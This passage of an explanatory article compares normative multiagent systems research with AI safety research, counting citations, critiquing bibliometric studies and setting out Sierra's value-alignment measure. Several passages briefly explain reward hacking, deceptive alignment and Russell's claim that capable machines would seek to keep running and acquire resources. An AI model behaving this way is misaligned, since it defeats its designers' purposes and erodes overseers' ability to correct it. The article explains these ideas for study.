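# Why normative multiagent systems research and AI safety research rarely cite each other

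## What are normative multiagent systems research and AI safety research?

Normative multiagent systems research, or "research on norms" for short, is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with rules for groups of artificial agents. It studies how to write rules down, choose good ones, and get agents to follow them, and how agents might learn or change rules on their own. AI safety research studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all from capable learned systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Researchers in both fields want artificial agents to act in line with human values. They rarely cite each other, partly because of the fields' different origins and how each defined its problem.

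### Agents and norms

An agent is a computer system that can act on its own in its environment to meet its design objectives. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen adopted this definition from Michael Wooldridge's textbook when they introduced normative multiagent systems research at the field's first symposium, in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). Examples include a warehouse robot and a program that bids in auctions for its owner. A multiagent system consists of several autonomous agents, software or human, that interact in a shared environment. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits behaviour in such a group.

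John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who in 1991 founded a series of computer-science workshops on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), wanted software specifications to state what should happen after someone does something forbidden. Programmers usually leave unwanted behaviour out of the software altogether, which Meyer and Wieringa thought was a mistake. Deontic logic has a notation for violations. In the version by the logician Alan Ross Anderson, O(p), "p is obligatory", is shorthand for □(¬p → S), which means that, necessarily, if p fails to hold, then S, where S stands for a sanction. The formula doesn't make ¬p impossible, so an agent can break the norm. When critics pointed out that many violations go unpunished, Anderson replied that S need only mean that a violation has occurred.

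*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of norms. Conventions are patterns of behaviour that spread through a population until they dominate, while prescriptions are obligations, prohibitions and permissions imposed by a designer or central authority. Railway passengers follow a convention when they let others off the train before boarding because everyone around them does, and a prescription when they buy a ticket because the operator requires one. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), a norm has emerged once adoption among agents reaches a predetermined threshold. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes mixed systems, in which agents start with prescriptions and develop them further through interaction. It also warns that, without oversight, conventions can become entrenched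 or shut out agents that do not conform.

The ticket also illustrates the field's other basic distinction, between regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible but has somebody detect and punish violations. In an example from the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a metro station uses regimentation when its barriers keep out anybody without a ticket. Many trains rely on enforcement, so a passenger can board without a ticket but risks a fine from an inspector.

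In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe two kinds of regimentation. Programmers can build the norm into the agent's decision making, or the platform can ignore the forbidden action or undo its effects, for instance by not delivering a message. Building the norm in requires access to the agent's code, which the host of an open marketplace usually lacks. Both kinds of regimentation reduce the agent's autonomy. Punishment preserves autonomy, but it works only where the platform can observe the violation, just as a city can fine speeding drivers only if it can measure their speed.

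Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, give a practical reason for software agents to have autonomy. Norms are general directives and no designer foresees every case, so the whole system is sometimes better off when an agent breaks a rule written for other circumstances, as when an ambulance driver runs a red light. Electronic institutions are online environments with explicit rules for the agents that enter them. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, accordingly complained that most implementations at the time relied on hard constraints and left the agents very little autonomy.

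Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the limiting case of enforcement in which the probability of detection is 1. This is mathematically convenient, but it holds only if the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by breaking the norm. A passenger who knows the inspector will come will still ride without a ticket if the fine is lower than the fare.

### From traffic laws for robots to human values

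The prescriptive line goes back to the problem of coordinating mobile robots at Stanford, where Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz worked. The Gofer project there aimed to put about a hundred robots in a planned building and let individual members of the department program them. No single programmer could manage all the robots' encounters. If the robots had to negotiate each encounter or appeal to a central controller, negotiations and appeals could swamp everyone. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed settling most encounters in advance with "social laws", such as a law that every robot keeps to the right of the path.

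They proved what such laws can achieve in a simple model, where robots move on a grid of n by n points and collide if two occupy the same point. Even if the robots have no sensors, a law can prevent every collision by keeping them all moving along one winding circuit that covers the grid. Each robot can then reach any goal in a number of steps proportional to n², but on a grid of 100 by 100 points it may need almost 10,000 moves to reach an adjacent point. If each robot can sense others one step away, a better law lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with first come, first served at the junctions. Under this law, robots neither collide nor block each other, and they can still plan near-optimal routes.

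Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find useful laws by itself, given a description of what the agents can do and which goals they might have. In general the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but they identified conditions under which it can be solved quickly. Their 1995 model assumes that every programmer obeys the law and can count on the others to do the same.

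The field held its first symposium a decade later, in April 2005 in Hatfield, England, and its second in March 2007 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre for computer science. After four days at Dagstuhl, the participants agreed to define a normative multiagent system as one with mechanisms to "represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce norms", to deliberate about norms, and to detect when agents violate or fulfil them. The definition reflects a change of interest, which Boella and colleagues describe as a move away from norms legislated from above and towards norms that arise among a system's own participants. When the participants at Dagstuhl voted on scenarios for the next generation of systems, more than half of the votes went to social settings such as the virtual world Second Life, and fewer than a fifth to electronic commerce under central control.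 Their editorial ranks normative systems on five levels of development. The lowest is off-line design by an all-powerful designer, and the highest, still in the future, is a level at which norms "create a new moral reality".

Human values were otherwise a marginal subject, and the field continued to describe norms as a way to keep order. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009), in *Normative Systems in Computer Science*, wrote that norms are used because interaction among autonomous systems needs to be coordinated, organised, guided, regulated or controlled. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012) ran another Dagstuhl seminar that aimed to produce a standard reference volume for the field. Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues (2015), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 15131)*, reported on a further seminar and defined a normative system in almost the same words as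 Meyer and Wieringa had in 1993.

Researchers in the field turned to moral values at the end of the 2010s. Montes and Sierra, writing in 2022, call the use of prescriptions to embed moral values a recent development and single out papers by Marc Serramià and colleagues from 2018 and 2020. Serramià's group rated how strongly each candidate norm supported the chosen values, then had an algorithm search for the best-supported consistent set. Montes and Sierra instead judge norms by their results. They simulate a society that collects and redistributes taxes, and score the tax rules by the state the society ends up in. Alignment here is a property of norms, measured by a number that an optimisation algorithm can try to increase. Their article opens with the risk that people might lose control over the systems meant to serve them, which would also be a natural opening for an AI safety paper.

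Established members of the field also took up the theme. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) cites "Addressing the Value Alignment Problem Through Online Institutions", a chapter by Pablo Noriega, Harko Verhagen, Julian Padget and Mark d'Inverno. Noriega had helped to organise the 2012 seminar and Verhagen the first symposium. The chapter appeared in a volume of workshop papers whose title lists "Ethics" right after "Norms".

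Judging by the addresses on their papers, the main groups studying norms are European. Carles Sierra, Nieves Montes, Noriega and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar belong to the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) outside Barcelona. Mehdi Dastani and Frank Dignum have worked at Utrecht University, and Leendert van der Torre at the University of Luxembourg. Guido Boella worked in Turin, Verhagen in Stockholm, and Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan in Nottingham.

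### AI safety, from superintelligence to language models

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, begin their account of AI safety with two writers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out so good or so catastrophic that researchers must study how to align it before anyone builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. In Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, the field's best known, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips makes so many that it uses up everything people need.

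*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, by Vishwanath and Slavkovik, puts the beginning much earlier, with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine's decisions had better be certain that its purpose is the same as theirs. His statement of the problem is hard to improve on, but it is less convincing as the start of a research community, because present work is much easier to trace back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

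*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, discusses safety problems in systems that a machine-learning researcher could build and test. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about machines that did not exist. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and it sorts five problems by their source. A wrong objective leads to harmful side effects and reward hacking. An objective that is impractical to evaluate often leads to the problem of scalable supervision, which researchers now mostly call scalable oversight. The learning process itself creates the problems of exploring safely and of coping with circumstances unlike those in training. The running example is a household cleaning robot that tries out quicker ways to mop but must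 not stick the mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells this example.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective while defeating its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera detects no dirt might learn to cover the camera. Oversight means checking what a system does, which gets hard when the system acts too often for people to judge each action or when the actions are too difficult for them to judge.

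The literature on norms describes something very like reward hacking, but more favorably. In their 2008 editorial, Boella and colleagues quote a comment on players of the computer game Quake who fire rockets at their own feet so that the blast carries them straight to the exit, skipping 90 percent of the level. An AI safety researcher would call this a design failure, but the editorial presents it as an example of the ingenuity players show when a designer tells them something cannot happen.

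Much current AI safety work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative answers and their judgements supply the reward for further training. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, became one of the method's main developers. The old problems recur here, because the model is rewarded for answers that evaluators prefer, which may differ from answers that are true, and evaluators cannot check everything. Vishwanath and Slavkovik add the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its trainers' goals while it pursues others, and they expect that risk to grow as models become more sophisticated. The responses that Roytburg and Miller name include alignment in the narrow sense (giving the system the right objective), control (constraining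 its harmful behaviour) and interpretability (auditing the model's internal mechanisms). The field has broadened since 2016. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also count monitoring and systemic effects as safety, including the cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse.

Much of this research is done at the companies that build the models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Dario Amodei now heads. Some is done at non-profits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in 2023.

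### Machine ethics and AI ethics

Plenty of people work on machines and human values without belonging to either community. Two further groups have names similar enough to cause confusion.

Machine ethicists try to build ethical theories into machines, drawing on Kant's duties, the utilitarian comparison of consequences, or virtues such as compassion. In a position paper for a Norwegian symposium in June 2025, Vishwanath and Slavkovik contrast this with the aim of alignment researchers, who want AI to behave as people intend. By that definition, a program that faithfully helps a swindler is aligned but unethical, although they also record broader definitions of alignment that appeal to shared human values. They also describe AI safety as pessimistic and machine ethics as hopeful, though the pessimism is more typical of Yudkowsky than of engineers who tune chatbots.

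Machine ethics is close to research on norms. Its researchers distinguish top-down methods, in which programmers encode moral rules beforehand, from bottom-up methods, in which the agent learns from its environment. This is nearly the same as the distinction between prescriptions and conventions. But machine ethicists ask how one agent should decide, which Boella and colleagues noted in 2008 is only part of what a normative multiagent system involves. Some people work in both fields, including Marija Slavkovik, who has written on "value engineering" for autonomous agents with Montes, Sierra and Nardine Osman.

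AI ethics is the larger neighbouring field. Its researchers study the harm that deployed systems do now, such as when a hiring program marks down women, under headings like fairness, accountability and transparency. They look for historical injustice in the data and in the institutions that use the system, whereas a safety researcher would look for a badly specified objective. Some of them regard the concern with extinction as a distraction that draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Some safety researchers complain in turn that calls for justice or inclusivity give engineers too little to implement.

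To measure this divide, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by keywords into 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 mixed. In the network of co-authors, 83.1 percent of links are within one camp. That number probably overstates the split, because it appears to leave out authors with a mixed record, who make up 51 percent of the network. Leaving them out yields exactly 83.1 from the separate percentages for safety (73.5) and ethics (68.2). The choice of conferences matters at least as much here, because it left out the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), the main venue for research on norms. Roytburg and Miller covered the large machine-learning and language-processing meetings and three specialised ones, so work on norms published only at AAMAS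 could not be counted.

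## How rarely do the two literatures cite each other?

No published study appears to measure how often normative multiagent systems researchers and AI safety researchers cite each other. The closest is Roytburg and Miller's comparison of AI safety and AI ethics, which measures co-authorship, not citations. A small hand count of reference lists can give only a rough idea of the gap.

### Five reference lists

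All five papers counted come from research on norms and are about value alignment, the topic on which that field comes closest to AI safety. If researchers on norms cite safety work anywhere, they should do so in papers like these.

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to compute how far a norm promotes a value, and Montes and Sierra made that number the target of an optimisation algorithm. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a branching diagram, with a vague idea such as fairness at the top and conditions that a computer can check at the bottom. In an app for people who help each other with daily tasks, the condition for fairness might be that nobody asks for help more often than they offer it. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) sets out a plan for AI that can recognise people's values,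 follow them and explain behaviour in terms of them. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) examines how an organisation could keep its norms and its members' values in agreement as both change.

A reference counts as AI safety here if it is about keeping capable AI systems from pursuing goals that people did not intend. Work on ethics guidelines, machine ethics or explainable AI does not count. Three entries have their own column because they are hard to classify: an article on values and alignment by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, a multi-author chapter on trustworthy AI, and the 2025 review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*.

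| Paper | Year | References | From AI safety | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra and colleagues | 2021 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Montes and Sierra | 2022 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Osman and d'Inverno | 2024 | 45 | 1 | 2 |
| Osman | 2025 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Ajmeri and colleagues | 2026 | 78 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 212 | 5 | 3 |

Ajmeri and colleagues cite the last four of their 78 entries for norm learning and norm revision, and the count relies on those in-text citations for these four.

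Five of the 212 references (2.4 percent) are to work on AI safety, and four of those are to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who argues that AI researchers should aim for machines provably aligned with human values. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) appears in two of the reference lists, and a 2017 article and a 2022 piece appear in one each. The fifth reference is a survey of AI alignment. None of the 212 is a technical safety paper, one that reports a training method, an experiment on a model or an evaluation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is missing from all five lists. The lists contain seven works by Shalom Schwartz, the social psychologist whose theory of basic human values many researchers on norms adopt, and Osman's 22 references include four on measures of income inequality.

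The authors cite Russell mainly to explain why their subject matters. Osman and d'Inverno call him a luminary and write that his call to arms "gave birth to the value alignment problem", and Osman quotes the same call in her first paragraph. Both papers then draw on psychology and logic. Sierra and colleagues go a little further and place their proposal within the approach that Russell stands for, in which engineers prove that a system complies with values. Ajmeri and colleagues cite the alignment survey once, in a list of neighbouring topics, and Russell twice, on machines that learn what people value. None of the five papers builds on a result from the safety literature.

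A broader definition of safety research would not change the result much. Some people include explainable AI, and Montes and Sierra cite two papers on it because they use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, to calculate how much each tax rule adds to the total. Adding these two papers and the three borderline works brings the count to ten out of 212, still under 5 percent. One of the two papers comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so Montes and Sierra evidently do read machine-learning research when they need it.

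The five reference lists are neither a random sample nor independent of each other. Four of the papers come from the same institute outside Barcelona, three have Nardine Osman as an author, and nine of the 22 works cited in Osman list her as an author or editor. The count therefore largely reflects the habits of one group. That group's choice of topic probably also makes the field look more likely to cite AI safety research than it is, since a paper on, say, the logic of permissions has even less reason to cite Russell.

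The count also runs in one direction only. It leaves out citations from five comparable works on or near the safety side: *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues; *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues; the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; and two papers of July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. The survey, which Ajmeri and colleagues cite in its 2025 journal version, would be the most informative to check. Ji and colleagues say they cover almost all major research agendas in the field, which they divide into learning from feedback, learning when circumstances shift, assurance and governance. If a survey that broad left out research on norms, lack of space would be an unlikely explanation.

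### How many citations to expect

A low citation count means little without a baseline. Research on norms is a small field, and small fields receive few citations even from researchers who have no bias against them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 percent of the papers relevant to AI safety research come from research on norms, and that a safety paper cites 50 works. If its references were a random sample of the relevant papers, it would cite 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 papers on norms on average, and the chance that it would cite none is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 percent. We should therefore expect a single safety paper to cite no research on norms. Twenty such papers, with 1,000 references between them, would cite 10 papers on norms on average, and the chance that they would cite none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If twenty papers did cite none, that would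 be strong evidence that something keeps safety researchers away from the literature on norms.

Roytburg and Miller list 58 references, and *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early attempt to measure the field in numbers, lists 56. None of these 114 references is about how to design, enforce or learn norms in multiagent systems. The closest, both in *AI safety*, are a paper on optimisation, rules and social norms and an article on explainability from the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. This absence is weak evidence, because if 1 percent of references were to such work, we would expect about 1.1 in 114, with a 32 percent chance of finding none. Both papers also count safety research from outside, so their references may not reflect what people who train and test models read.

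The calculation wrongly assumes that each reference is an independent draw. Authors copy references from their own earlier papers and from each other, and they cite in clusters, so a researcher who finds one paper on norms will probably cite three. Twenty papers from a single laboratory may carry hardly more information than one. The chance of a zero is therefore at least 1 in 23,000, and a real study would need to sample papers from many groups.

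Because the fields differ in size, we should also expect different citation rates in each direction. AI safety is almost certainly the larger field, since Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers on safety alone at just twelve conferences. Norms researchers who write about value alignment should therefore come across safety papers fairly often, while safety researchers could work for years without coming across a paper on norms. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a tenth of the works relevant to the five papers in the table come from AI safety. If those papers chose their references at random from the relevant works, they would contain about 21 references to AI safety. They actually contain five, which would match random choice only if safety made up about 2.4 percent of the relevant works. On these assumptions, the low count on the norms side is stronger evidence of a citation gap than the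 two zeros on the safety side.

This argument depends on which safety papers count as relevant. Montes and Sierra could reasonably reply that a paper on tax rules for simulated agents needs to cite work on genetic algorithms and the Gini index, but not work on chatbots. It is less clear that this reply works for Ajmeri and colleagues, because they write about agents that learn their owners' values, a subject safety researchers have published a great deal about. To settle such disputes without relying on personal judgment, a researcher could find the earlier safety papers whose wording is most similar to each paper on norms, then check how many of them that paper cites.

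Any such study would also need to measure how often researchers fail to cite related work within their own field. For example, Ajmeri and colleagues published a paper on the alignment of norms with values at AAMAS in 2026. Sierra and colleagues, Montes and Sierra, Osman and d'Inverno, and Osman had all written on that subject in the previous five years. Ajmeri and colleagues cite none of those four papers, although they do cite other work from the Barcelona institute. Missing citations in AI safety papers are therefore evidence of a divide only if they are more common than missing citations between papers in the same field.

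### Co-authors instead of citations

Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship rather than citation. They argue that writing a paper together is the most direct sign that people engage with each other's research, whereas citations are noisy, reveal little about what the citing author took from a work, and run in one direction. Direction matters here, because a small field that reads a large one without being read in return is in a very different position from two fields that ignore each other. They also concede that their method misses passive influence. For example, a co-authorship network does not show that Osman has twice cited Russell's book.

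Their main figure, that 83.1 percent of collaborations fall within one camp, is far above the roughly 51 percent that would result if people paired up at random. The 51 percent is based on the 1,233 people in the network who write only on safety and the 1,003 who write only on ethics. It excludes people who write on both, because the 83.1 percent appears to leave them out too.

The other headline result is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps, but their results are about authors. They trace the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and find that the 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors appear on 88.1 percent of these chains. When they kept the network the same and assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure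 was 86.4 percent. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. A few very prolific people hold any large co-author network together, however its members are labeled, so the 88.1 percent figure is almost no evidence about the divide between safety and ethics.

Their claim that the connection is unusually fragile also looks doubtful. They removed the best-connected authors step by step and report that links between the camps collapsed much faster than in their random comparisons, but by their own figures the real network lost less than either artificial one. With 200 authors gone, the top 5 percent were still on 50.8 percent of the chains in the real network, against 47.5 percent with shuffled labels and 18.3 percent with randomly rewired links.

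Better evidence gets less attention in their paper. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent are connected through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent if the researchers were labeled at random. This points to separation, but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are connected that closely. Ethics researchers seem to be thinly connected in general, so part of the apparent gap between the two fields may be gaps within ethics.

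To repeat this exercise for norms and safety, researchers should keep the shuffled labels but count citations instead of co-authors. Shuffling provides a baseline for the whole network, as the invented 1 percent does above, without requiring a guess at how large the fields are.

### Would the filter have caught research on norms?

Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers may not include any research on norms, under either heading. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, and neither AAMAS nor JAIR was a source. Research on norms does appear elsewhere. One of the first papers by Marc Serramià and colleagues on choosing norms by moral values appeared in 2018 at the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which is among the twelve, but the study only covers papers from 2020 onward.

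Papers published in the right venues and years could still be excluded because of their wording. Roytburg and Miller kept a paper for further checks if it matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, such as "reward hacking", "power-seeking", "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". None of the terms concern norms, sanctions or multiagent systems, and the list includes "value misalignment" but not "value alignment". Four of the five papers in the table contain none of the terms in their titles or abstracts. The fifth, Osman, matches only on "explainability".

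Osman's case is odd because "explainability" is on the safety list. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matches that come from that list, so a paper whose only match is "explainability" scores 1. If Osman's paper had appeared at one of their conferences and passed the later check, they would have counted it as pure safety research, although it sets out a plan for value-aware multiagent systems and has only one safety reference.

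The later check would probably have excluded less research on norms than the first stage did. Roytburg and Miller gave the titles and abstracts that passed the first stage to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics. Their instructions list value alignment as part of AI safety. Sierra and colleagues' abstract opens with "Value alignment in AI", so it would have had a good chance of being classified as safety if the first stage had not excluded it.

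Roytburg and Miller tested their terms on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The terms found about 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers. But Roytburg and Miller drew those papers from the same surveys they had used to write the list of terms. The test therefore cannot show whether the terms miss literature that the surveys leave out, which is the question for research on norms.

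The missing terms would need to be specific. In machine learning, "norm" usually means the length of a vector, so including the word alone would bring in thousands of papers about the mathematics of neural networks. "Normative system", "social norm" and "multiagent system" would work better.

### What other surveys of AI safety left out

Two further studies have tried to map AI safety research, but they define the field differently. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to show that the field is much wider than worries about human extinction. On 1 November 2023 they searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references to and from 11 influential papers, and kept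 383 after reading them all.

Their search terms are more likely to catch research on norms, because "align" matches "value alignment". Three of the five papers in the table would pass on wording alone, but all three either came out after the search or had appeared only as a workshop paper and a preprint. Montes and Sierra published in a journal early enough to be included, but their paper would still have failed because its abstract never mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. It uses the words common in their field, which are agents, norms and systems. The reviewers also included a paper only if they were persuaded that its authors were motivated by a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and a designer of tax rules might not be.

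Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers discuss their work. This strongly affects their picture of the field. The most common risk in the 383 papers they included is noise and outliers in data, such as mislabelled pictures that cause a classifier to make errors. They grouped the terms in titles and abstracts into four clusters, on people and society, reinforcement learning under safety constraints, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. None of these is about rules for groups of agents, and they don't look much like the field that Bostrom and Yudkowsky started. A citation study that used these papers to represent AI safety would mostly measure how far research on norms is from robust statistics.

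Juric and colleagues' earlier study is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including AI ethics, fairness, reward hacking and value alignment. They adjusted the search terms until about 90 percent of a sample of the results were relevant, which excludes irrelevant papers but can also exclude relevant ones that use other words. Their search terms did not include norms or multiagent systems. For value alignment, they required "value alignment" or "alignment problem" together with both "artificial" and "ethics", so they missed papers that discussed the subject without using the word "ethics".

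The results were far from what most people now mean by AI safety. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most articles on technical safety, with 249, and the popular techniques included decision trees and fuzzy systems. Reward hacking was among the rarest topics. Even so, Juric and colleagues judged value alignment to be the most important subject for the long term. Sierra and colleagues had just presented the first version of their formal account of value alignment at an AAMAS workshop. Juric and colleagues also noticed that many safety researchers put their ideas only into preprints, blog posts and comments, and warned that this made "reinventing more likely".

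## Do the two fields mean the same thing by value alignment?

The two fields mostly mean different things by value alignment. Researchers on norms usually ask whether a rule moves a group of agents towards what people value, while AI safety researchers ask whether a trained system pursues the goals its developers had in mind. Yet papers in both fields quote or cite Stuart Russell in their introductions, and someone who read only those introductions could mistake the two for a single field.

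### Russell's call for provable alignment

In a 2014 online discussion about "the myth of AI", Russell proposed that researchers stop aiming at pure intelligence and instead "build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". A designer gives a machine a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the machine searches for the outcome with the highest score. He warned that if the formula covers only some of the things people care about, the search will often push the others to extreme values, since the score does not depend on them. King Midas similarly got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, but it was not what he wanted. Russell added that any sufficiently capable machine would prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

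Osman opens her plan with Russell's sentence. Noriega and Plaza, who work at the same institute as Osman, quote the surrounding passage in a footnote in *Four Settings and a Proposal*. *Position* (2024), a review of researchers' goals for aligning AI with people, quotes another remark by Russell, from 2014, that a helpful autonomous system has to align its values with those of the humans around it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) cite his 2019 book when they define the alignment problem in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

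In the 2015 Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell called his phrase deliberately provocative, because "provably" and "human values" seem incompatible. He hoped that people's behaviour reveals much of what they value. A household robot that watches its owner crawl out of bed, grind brown things in a noisy machine and then look happy should learn that the owner values coffee in the morning. It would do this by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers what score the person is trying to maximise. A proof would then show that the machine had the basics right and could not be very harmful, even if it missed some parts of human values.

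Russell used "values" to mean preferences. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, had written that nobody agrees on which values AI should share, and Russell replied that Gardels had misunderstood him. Gardels printed the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*, with a passage from Russell's 2019 book. In the passage, Russell explains that he uses "value" in its technical sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He proposes that machines predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer, and that they treat these predictions as highly uncertain.

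This fits poorly with the research on norms that quotes Russell. Sierra and colleagues write of imbuing intelligent systems with values, and so do Noriega and Plaza, who want the people behind a system to agree on an explicit list of values at the start. The disagreement is smaller than the wording suggests, since Sierra and colleagues define a value as a set of preferences between states of the world. But their formula takes those preferences as given numbers, so it leaves out Russell's uncertainty about them.

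Neither field has kept the word "provably". Noriega and Plaza relax it to "objectively", meaning that somebody can observe how far a system's behaviour is consistent with a chosen set of values, and leave provable alignment for later study. Ngo and colleagues drop it because, they write, current neural networks are effectively black boxes, so nobody can formally verify that a network will reliably behave as intended.

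### How Sierra and colleagues score a norm

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of transitions, in each of which an action leads from one state to another. In their simplest example, a state records how much money a person has, and the action "salary received" leads to a state in which that amount has increased by the salary.

Sierra and colleagues define a value as a preference between pairs of states. For a given agent and value, the function Prf(s, s′) returns a number from −1 to 1 for how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s, with zero meaning that the agent likes both equally. Somebody who values gender equality would give a positive number to a move from a state with a pay gap to one without. The number should depend only on properties that matter to the value, such as equal salaries and equal parental leave, not on whether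 engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros. Sierra and colleagues leave open how to turn such properties into a number in general.

Each preference belongs to one agent and one value, so finding the preferences of a society with several values means combining them. Taking a plain average over values first gives the same result as taking it over people first. With other methods the order can matter, so a group may have to agree on a procedure as well as on its values.

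A norm changes the transitions. If a country introduces a 20% income tax, "salary received" no longer leads to x plus the salary but to x plus 0.8 times the salary. Sierra and colleagues call the world with the norm applied a normative world, and they measure the norm by what happens there. They consider every path through the normative world, a path being a chain of transitions in which each begins where the last one ended. The degree of alignment of norm n with value v is then the average preference per transition:

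Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all transitions on all paths) ÷ (total number of those transitions)

A positive result means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative one means it is misaligned. A realistic world has too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose sampling some at random and limiting their length. They compare two norms by subtracting one's degree of alignment from the other's, which gives the relative alignment. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) restates the scheme for AI decision-making, and Montes and Sierra use a computer to search for the norms that score best.

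Sierra and colleagues tried the scheme on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The players repeat the game ten times under one of three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, or a rising tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. One way they measure inequality is to divide the difference between the players' total gains by the larger total. An agent who values equality in this sense prefers states with a lower ratio.

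If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates in five rounds out of ten, their totals without a tax are 30 and 75, so inequality ends at 45/75, or 0.6. With the rising tax the totals are 15 and 35, and inequality ends at 20/35, or about 0.57. When the changes from each round are added, the intermediate values cancel out, so only the starting and final inequality matter. If two players with nothing count as equal, the average per round is −0.060 without the tax and −0.057 with it. The rising tax therefore has a relative alignment of about +0.003, which is very small. Sierra and colleagues report only the ranking, and by this measure the rising tax ranked first whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. The flat tax tied with no tax because it shrinks both totals by a third and leaves their ratio unchanged.

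The simulated players choose at random, and more generally the model treats all transitions as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In their example, two cooperating players under the rising tax keep 3 each, the same as two defecting players, so the tax removes the whole reward for mutual cooperation. Real players might notice this and stop cooperating, but the tax's score doesn't reflect that risk because the simulated players can't respond to the tax.

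### Alignment as a property of a trained system

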